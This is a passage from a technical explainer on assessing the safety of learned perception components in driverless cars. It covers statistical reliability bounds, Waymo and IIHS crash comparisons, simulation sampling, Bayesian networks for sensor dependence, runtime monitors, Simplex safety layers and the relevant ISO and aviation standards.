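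Raising the prior confidence from 80 to 90 per cent reduces the number of test demands needed by 90,000, but the test cannot show which figure was justified. Checking that would require knowing how often similar designs met their goals. Scoring the engineers on questions with known answers may help, but the prior still depends on their judgement. The method does at least express that judgement as a single number that others can dispute.

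After a single failure, the result also depends on the lowest failure probability the assessor considers possible, which is a further judgement. Suppose the engineers were 90 per cent confident, and one of the 83,000 demands ended in failure. The worst prior now has its weight on this lowest value instead of on the goal, because a nearly perfect brake would hardly ever produce the failure. Confidence in the claim drops from 95 to 17 per cent if the lowest value is one in ten million, and to 0.2 per cent if it is one in a billion. Few engineers could justify choosing one of these values over the other.

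### What changes for a learned component

All these calculations assume that the test demands resemble those in use, that the component stays the same, and that each demand is drawn independently. All three assumptions can easily fail for a learned component.

Suppose a new, much better camera network detects every pedestrian in 300,000 demands, a fifth of them at night. The bound of 0.00001 applies to that mixture of day and night. The 60,000 night demands alone give a weaker bound of 0.00005, which is the strongest that a delivery firm driving only after dark can claim. If it never snowed during the tests, they support no claim about detection in snow.

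Retraining produces a different network, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free demands goes back to zero each time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes versions of conservative Bayesian inference that keep some of the old evidence after a change, if the assessor can assume that the change was an improvement. That is a strong assumption for a retrained network, because joint misses can increase even when the overall miss rate falls. Another proposal, confidence bootstrapping, limits the first deployment so that little can go wrong, and relaxes the limits as safe operation accumulates.

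Successive images of one pedestrian are not independent draws either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with a second unknown, the probability $\lambda$ that a test fails if the one before it failed. Under their model, when failures are rare, the chance of a clean record is roughly

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ tests}) \approx \big(1-(1-\lambda)\,p\big)^n,$$

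so the upper bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/\big((1-\lambda)n\big)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the manufacturer needs three million tests instead of 300,000. A clean record contains no failures from which to estimate $\lambda$, so the assessor needs a prior belief about that as well.

Even counting the failures can be difficult. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the log doesn't show whether it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, usually with a simulation. Many logs also record that a decision was wrong, but not whether the car braked needlessly or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad found that these coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

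### Driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. The estimate applies the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By June 2026, one company's cars had driven almost that far, although proving safety this way had seemed unachievable in 2016.

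On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below follow from the counts if one treats the human rate as exactly known:

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
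|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Road testing worked here because matching human drivers is a much easier target than meeting aircraft rules. At an average speed of 20 miles an hour, human drivers have about four serious crashes per million hours, roughly 4,000 times the aircraft target of one per billion hours.

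A comparison of crashes per mile can still be unfair. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the human benchmark, the location and the driving conditions. For its human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes from the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

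Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but an independent comparison points the same way. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles in the same areas. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read every report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They then compared the remaining crashes with those that human drivers had reported:

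| Crashes | Waymo | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Struck from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The overall reduction of 68 per cent is well established for these cars and places. The cyclist figure is much less certain, and the true rate could be anywhere from far below the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo's larger dataset greatly reduces the uncertainty for cyclists, although it counts only crashes with injuries.

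Both comparisons still involve judgement. Teoh and colleagues considered 25 of the 64 crashes clearly reportable and 39 possibly so, and cautiously counted them all. Counting only the clear cases would have raised the reduction from 68 to 88 per cent, so their reading of short and partly censored reports affected the result more than chance did.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That probably explains part of the fall in injuries but not most of it, because crashes in which airbags deployed fell by a similar proportion, and airbags deploy in empty cars too.

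Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's rate differs from that of human drivers. The IIHS study found none for Waymo over 50 million miles, but the expected number at the human rate was only 1.1, so an average human driver would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record. Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six. If Waymo had two fatal crashes over that distance, the confidence interval for its rate would run from 4 to 120 per cent of the human rate. Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report deaths separately. The data are also inconclusive for head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, of which Waymo had nine against an expected 13.

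It is also hard to judge a single software version from the data, because Waymo pools the miles of all its releases to have enough crashes to analyse. The latest version might be better or worse than the average. No crash rate is available for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people.

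Such records can replace an expert's estimate of how often a whole car crashes, but they don't provide the probabilities in its fault tree. When a car avoids a pedestrian, there is no public record of which sensors detected the person.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

A simulator can produce the failures that roads supply too slowly. Importance sampling makes it more efficient by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in use, $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation and $m(x)$ equals 1 for a failure, the estimate from $N$ simulated demands is

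$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, m(x_i).$$

In the earlier rain example, 5 per cent of demands came in heavy rain, and in 2 per cent of those both sensors missed the pedestrian. A simulation could put half of its demands in heavy rain, giving each a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and give each of the others a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Out of 10,000 demands, there would be on average about 100 joint misses in rain, which count as 10, and 0.3 in other weather, which count as 0.5. The estimate is 10.5/10,000, or 0.00105, which is the correct value. Ordinary sampling would need about 52,000 demands for the same precision.

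The cross-entropy method goes further by adjusting $q$ step by step towards the situations that produce failures. Salako and Muhammad note that developers have applied both methods to complete driving systems, but such methods typically need validated simulation models or detailed data.

The precision of the estimate depends only on the number of simulated demands, so it doesn't reveal errors in the simulator. If the simulated rain were too light, and the radar missed 5 per cent of pedestrians in it instead of 20 per cent, the estimate would fall from 0.00105 to about 0.0003. More runs would narrow the interval around the wrong number. An error in the assumed frequency of rain would have a similar effect, because the weights depend on that frequency.

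Waymo used simulation to study fatal crashes before it had driven enough miles to measure its own rate of them. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but it can't reveal fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

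Dependence between sensors is especially hard to simulate, because if programmers draw each sensor's errors separately, the errors are independent no matter how many demands they simulate. To reproduce the joint misses that rain causes, they have to model how the same raindrops affect both sensors. They can check this model against road data for ordinary rain, where joint misses are common enough to count, but a good match there does not show that the model is right for a cloudburst that the test cars never drove through.

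## How does a learned component fit into a safety model?

In the braking system's fault tree, the camera network is a single basic event with an average miss probability of 0.01. An analyst could instead give the camera network a separate miss rate for each driving condition, or build a Bayesian network in which the conditions affect both the camera and the radar. In the calculation below, separate camera rates alone leave the top-event probability at 0.00021, while the Bayesian network raises it to 0.00097.

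### One rate, several rates or a Bayesian network

Suppose a fifth of all demands come at night and 5 per cent in heavy rain, which is equally likely by day and by night. Darkness affects only the camera, but rain affects both sensors. These invented miss rates still average 0.01 for the camera network and 0.02 for the radar:

| Condition | Share of demands | Camera network misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
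|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 76% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Dry night | 19% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Rainy day | 4% | 7% | 21% | 1.47% |
| Rainy night | 1% | 15% | 21% | 3.15% |

The last column assumes that the misses are independent within each condition.

With one average rate per sensor, the analyst multiplies 0.01 by 0.02, adds the brake and gets the usual 0.00021.

If the analyst splits only the camera network's rate, the tree for a rainy night gives a joint miss probability of 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003, about a tenth of the true figure. The top-event probability averaged over the four conditions is again 0.00021, because the radar's rate is the same in all of them. The split is still useful for recalculating the risk when driving conditions change, as it does for the delivery firm that drives mostly after dark.

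In the Bayesian network, arrows run from "rain" to both sensors and from "night" to the camera. Weighting the last column by the share of demands gives a joint miss probability of 0.00096 and a top-event probability of 0.00097, more than four times the ordinary tree's figure. The sensors' misses are dependent because a miss by the camera network is evidence of rain. Given a camera miss, the probability of rain rises from 5 to 43 per cent, which raises the radar's miss rate from 2 to 9.6 per cent.

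Four ordinary fault trees, one for each condition and each with its own rates for both sensors, would give the same answer. A Bayesian network is more convenient when the car cannot detect rain with certainty, and it also helps analysts compare remedies. A cover that stopped rain from affecting the radar would lower the top-event probability from 0.00097 to 0.00011, while headlights that made the camera network as good by night as by day would lower it only to 0.00079. A single ordinary tree would predict that the cover only halves the risk. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) proposes measures of causal influence for such comparisons, modelled on the importance measures that analysts already use to rank events in a fault tree.

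The Bayesian network captures only the dependence that its conditions explain. If it predicted about ten joint misses in 10,000 demands but a test of both sensors produced 44, something other than rain would have to explain most of them. Parked vans might hide pedestrians from both sensors, for example. The analyst could add that condition or, if nobody can identify it, draw an arrow directly from the camera network to the radar and enter the measured rate.

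Filling in the table takes data from every condition, including the rare ones. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an image detector on a public collection of driving scenes. It found 65 per cent of the 24,650 people in them, and also 65 per cent by day in clear weather. On rainy nights it found 58 per cent, and in fog at dawn or dusk only 5 people out of 22. To avoid reading too much into small counts, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

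$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{\text{found}+1}{\text{found}+\text{missed}+2}.$$

For the fog this gives 6/24, or 0.25. A single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, gives 1/3 instead of zero.

Herd and colleagues use fog as an example of a condition where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. That seems to overrate the detector. A 95 per cent interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, so recall is very probably much worse in fog than elsewhere, although the evidence is weaker if the 22 people came from only a few images.

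They also argue against a single Bayesian network for a whole vehicle, because it is hard to build and maintain, and prefer a separate model for each component. They leave combining the components to future work. They are probably right about a complete car, but two sensors that share a few conditions need only a small network. Separate models would hide the dependence between the sensors unless someone combined the models condition by condition.

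### Monitors that judge whether to trust the network

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while the car is driving, whether the camera network can be trusted. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types. One checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers specified, another compares the input with the training data, and the third looks for signs of error in the network's output or internal activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a similar division, in guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, between a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

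Adding a monitor replaces the basic event "camera network misses" in the fault tree with an AND gate. The failure now occurs only if the network misses the pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm. This assumes that the car responds safely to an alarm, for example by slowing down.

A monitor can catch most of the network's misses and still reduce the top-event probability only slightly. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the misses in dry weather but only 10 per cent of those in rain, or 56 per cent overall. The top-event probability falls only from 0.00097 to 0.00083, because nearly all the misses that the network and radar share happen in rain. An analyst who multiplied average rates would expect these joint misses to fall by more than half. The manufacturer therefore has to measure the monitor on the network's misses, particularly those that the radar shares.

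Developers have often tested monitors on the easier task of recognising images unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect detector of such images for two image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images. It missed more errors when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had handled correctly.

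Dario and colleagues scored all three types of monitor on the errors of a network that finds the runway in images of a landing. The network was wrong on 20 per cent of 2,212 simulated images. Their results imply these shares:

| What the monitor checks | Network's errors caught | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and attitude | 23% | 21% |
| Brightness, saturation and similar properties of the image | 20% | 19% |
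| Network's internal values | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected a given share of images at random would catch, on average, the same share of errors. By that standard, the first two monitors were hardly better than chance, and only the third was clearly useful. Together, the monitors also rejected 39 per cent of the images that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues accept that the monitors raise too many false alarms for safety-critical use at present. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones are possible.

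On artificially damaged images, the monitor that checks image properties appeared to do much better. With heavy noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, including the 18 per cent that the network still got right. With medium frosted blur, it caught only about 15 per cent of the errors.

False alarms are also the main problem in *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), which monitors a lidar detector on recorded drives. The monitor uses the detector's internal activations over four successive frames to predict whether the detector has missed any road user in the corridor ahead. In 15 per cent of the 6,019 test frames, the detector had missed at least one.

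| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms on frames without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the last of these settings, a car that slowed down at every alarm could hardly drive. Using several frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate at that setting from 82 to 76 per cent, which is still far too high. The detector's own confidence predicted its misses less well than random guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, at least one of which the detector finds with high confidence.

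A monitor trained on examples of a detector's misses can do better than one that checks only for unfamiliar inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal features of a person detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. The monitor uses a learned measure of their agreement to accept or reject each image. With the threshold set to reject 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5 per cent of people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3 per cent in all images. With three monitors that checked only for unfamiliar inputs, the figure for accepted images was about 65 per cent at most.

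The improvement was much smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The monitor reduced the share of people missed by 57 per cent on ordinary images but by only 16 per cent in bad weather. Weather is therefore a shared cause of failure for the detector and its monitor, and a safety model needs an arrow from "rain" to the monitor as well.

The car also needs a way to handle the images that a monitor rejects. If it brakes for each one, it will miss fewer pedestrians but make needless stops. Many perception errors, such as missing a parked car on the other side of the road, don't endanger anyone. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore also tests whether a monitor intervenes only when an error is hazardous.

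### A verified layer behind the learned one

The Simplex design pairs a simple component that engineers can fully verify with a more capable one that they cannot. In a car, the capable component normally drives, and the simple one takes over if the car is about to leave the range of safe states. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, introduced the design for control systems.

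Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier version for detecting obstacles, called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer finds obstacles with a conventional geometric algorithm that uses lidar data and involves no training. At distance $x$, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. From this, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the learned detector misses a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop.

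Such a layer has no information about lanes, so it tends to brake too often and may stop for a car parked in the next lane. The learned system detects lanes, but designers usually keep learned outputs out of the safety layer so that their errors can't affect it. Synergistic Simplex allows the safety layer to use them only if, in a diagram of which functions depend on which, no path leads from the lane detector to the learned obstacle detector or back. Under this condition, Bansal and colleagues prove that if the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector works, the probability of a system failure is still zero, as in Perception Simplex.

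They exclude any function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a shared stage that prepares the images, because one fault there could make the detector miss a pedestrian and cause an error in the safety layer too. They also exclude functions that use the obstacle detector's output, because linking those functions to the safety layer would create a loop, which their model doesn't cover.

This independence condition is weaker than the independence assumption in a fault tree because it concerns the flow of information, not how often the two detectors fail together. Heavy rain could cause errors in both the lane detector and the obstacle detector even if there is no path between them. In the test system, both outputs also came from one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, which uses the same camera and lidar data for both.

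The proof offers no protection if both detectors fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error causes a failure directly, $f_2$ the probability that an unguarded obstacle miss does, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both detectors fail, the probabilities of system failure are:

| Design | Formula | With $f_1 = 0.1$, $f_2 = 0.9$, $f_3 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
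| Learned system alone | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$ | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ | 0.505 |

The size of the additional risk, which Bansal and colleagues call marginal, depends on how often the detectors fail together. If each detector fails on 1 per cent of demands, then with the invented values in the table, Perception Simplex fails on 0.1 per cent of all demands. Synergistic Simplex fails on 0.104 per cent if the detectors fail independently, but on 0.22 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

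The simulations didn't test this, because the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct. They made the learned system miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time and neither Simplex design did. With the obstacle in the next lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route only once, while Synergistic Simplex completed it seven times. In a separate simulator, the safety layer reported the obstacle to the route planner instead of simply overriding the planner, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

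The guarantee also assumes that every sensor works and that every obstacle is either standing still or moving away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. An analyst who adds a safety layer to the braking system's fault tree should therefore include an event for "pedestrian outside the verified conditions". If half of the pedestrians both sensors miss are outside those conditions, the guarantee covers only the other half.

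### Revising an expert-built model in operation

Engineers can also keep the experts' fault tree and revise it as operating data arrive. *Safety + AI* (Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example of this approach. A learning algorithm first uses sensor records to learn how the system normally behaves. When a new record falls outside that pattern, the method identifies the readings responsible and checks whether the fault tree accounts for them. If it doesn't, the method recommends adding a missing event or correcting a gate.

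The researchers tried this on an invented aircraft fuel system with eight sensors. In one scenario, fuel flow dropped because of a pump fault that was already in the tree. In another, the temperature in the front tank fell to −65 °C and the flow stopped. The tree had no event for cold fuel, so the method recommended adding one. In a further scenario, the central tank stopped supplying the front tank. The tree contained all the relevant events, but they did not lead to low fuel in the front tank because an AND gate should have been an OR gate. Once the researchers changed the gate, the tree accounted for the failure.

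This addresses the expert's hardest problem, which is finding causes that nobody thought of. But the data were hypothetical, and Gheraibia and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so the example illustrates the method without showing how often it would work. The method also depends on failures looking unusual in the data. A wet connector that cuts off both of the car's sensors would stand out in the records, but if a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian on a clear day, every reading might look normal.

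Later methods mostly revise probabilities instead of gates. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives the arrows of a Bayesian network partly from a fault tree. Experts fill in some of the network's probability tables, and operating data can later refine them. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) keeps updating a Bayesian network while the system runs. It compares the system's current inputs with the training data and lowers the confidence placed in the learned component as the two diverge. It is therefore also a monitor and has the weakness that Guérin and colleagues found, since a learned component can fail on familiar inputs.

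Such an update adds new counts to a prior, as in the estimates of common-cause parameters. Suppose the experts estimate that the radar misses 21 per cent of pedestrians in heavy rain, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of 100 demands. The fleet then records 400 demands in heavy rain, with 120 misses. The new estimate is

$$\frac{21+120}{100+400} = 0.282,$$

which raises the top-event probability from 0.00097 to about 0.0013. If the analyst had given the experts' estimate the weight of 2,000 demands, the same records would have raised the radar's rate only to 22.5 per cent and the top-event probability to about 0.0010. The choice of weight matters most for rare conditions, where new data arrive slowly.

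The condition a record belongs to may also be uncertain. Herd and colleagues split each observation between the possible conditions according to their probabilities. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it was raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. When they deliberately labelled some clear-weather observations as fog at dawn, the detector appeared better in fog than it was. Even a few wrong labels had a visible effect because there were so few genuine observations of fog at dawn.

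Joint misses are the hardest to learn about in operation, because when both sensors miss a pedestrian, the car has no record that anyone was there. Suppose 10,000 demands include 100 misses by the camera network and 200 by the radar, ten of them shared. If the log records a pedestrian only when at least one sensor detects them, it will show 90 misses by the camera network, 190 by the radar and none by both. An automatic update based on this log would treat the sensors as never missing the same pedestrian. To find joint misses, the manufacturer needs another source, such as human labels for a sample of the recordings, or later frames in which the pedestrian appears.

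*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses indicators from the system's operation to raise or lower confidence in individual claims in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. According to the paper, the thresholds for these indicators may need a lot of tuning, and regulators may prefer periodic summaries to a live stream of signals.

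### What the standards ask

Four industry documents and a method from the University of York cover different parts of the problem:

| Document | Learned components | Dependent failures |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), cars | No rules specific to trained networks | Analysis of shared causes and of failures that spread between parts |
| ISO 21448 (2022), cars | Hazards from the limits of a sensor or algorithm that has no fault | Conditions that trigger such hazards, which may affect several sensors |
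| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), cars | Requirements, data, testing, safety argument and monitoring in use | Builds on the two standards above |
| ARP4761A (2023), aircraft | No method specific to trained networks | Common-mode, zonal and external-event analyses |
| AMLAS (2021), any sector | A safety case for one learned component | Left mainly to the system's safety analysis |

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Its numerical failure targets apply to random hardware faults, and for software it relies on prescribed development and test methods. Engineers may meet a strict safety requirement with two redundant parts that each satisfy a less strict one, but only if they show that the parts are sufficiently independent. For the braking system, miss rates measured in separate tests would not show sufficient independence.

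A neural network that processes camera images and misses a pedestrian in glare has no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard and requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger it. If they list these conditions for each sensor, heavy rain will appear on the lists for both the camera and the radar, which should prompt the analyst to link the two sensors in the model. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

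ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly ban a safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs, although Bansal and colleagues cite it and the aviation software standard DO-178C as prohibiting this. But a component that a safety function relies on normally has to meet that function's requirements itself, which a learned lane detector can't easily do. A manufacturer that wanted to use Synergistic Simplex would still have to convince an assessor to accept its proof as a substitute.

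ARP4761A, from the engineering association SAE International, describes how to assess the safety of civil aircraft. Besides meeting the one-in-a-billion target, designers must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Analysts look for problems that could disable redundant parts together, such as software errors and bad batches of components. They also consider everything that shares a compartment, and outside events such as bird strikes. Instead of a failure probability, software receives a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. A camera network's measured miss rate is neither a hardware failure rate nor a measure of careful development, so it doesn't fit easily into this assessment.

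AMLAS guides developers through six stages, from defining the learned component's role to deploying it, and each stage produces evidence for the safety case. The component's safety requirements come from an earlier analysis of the whole system, so an error in that analysis can make the requirements wrong. If the analysis allowed 0.0002 joint misses per demand and assumed independence, the camera network's target would be 0.01 misses per demand. But in the rain and night figures above, the radar misses 9.6 per cent of the pedestrians whom the camera network misses, so the target would have to be about 0.002.
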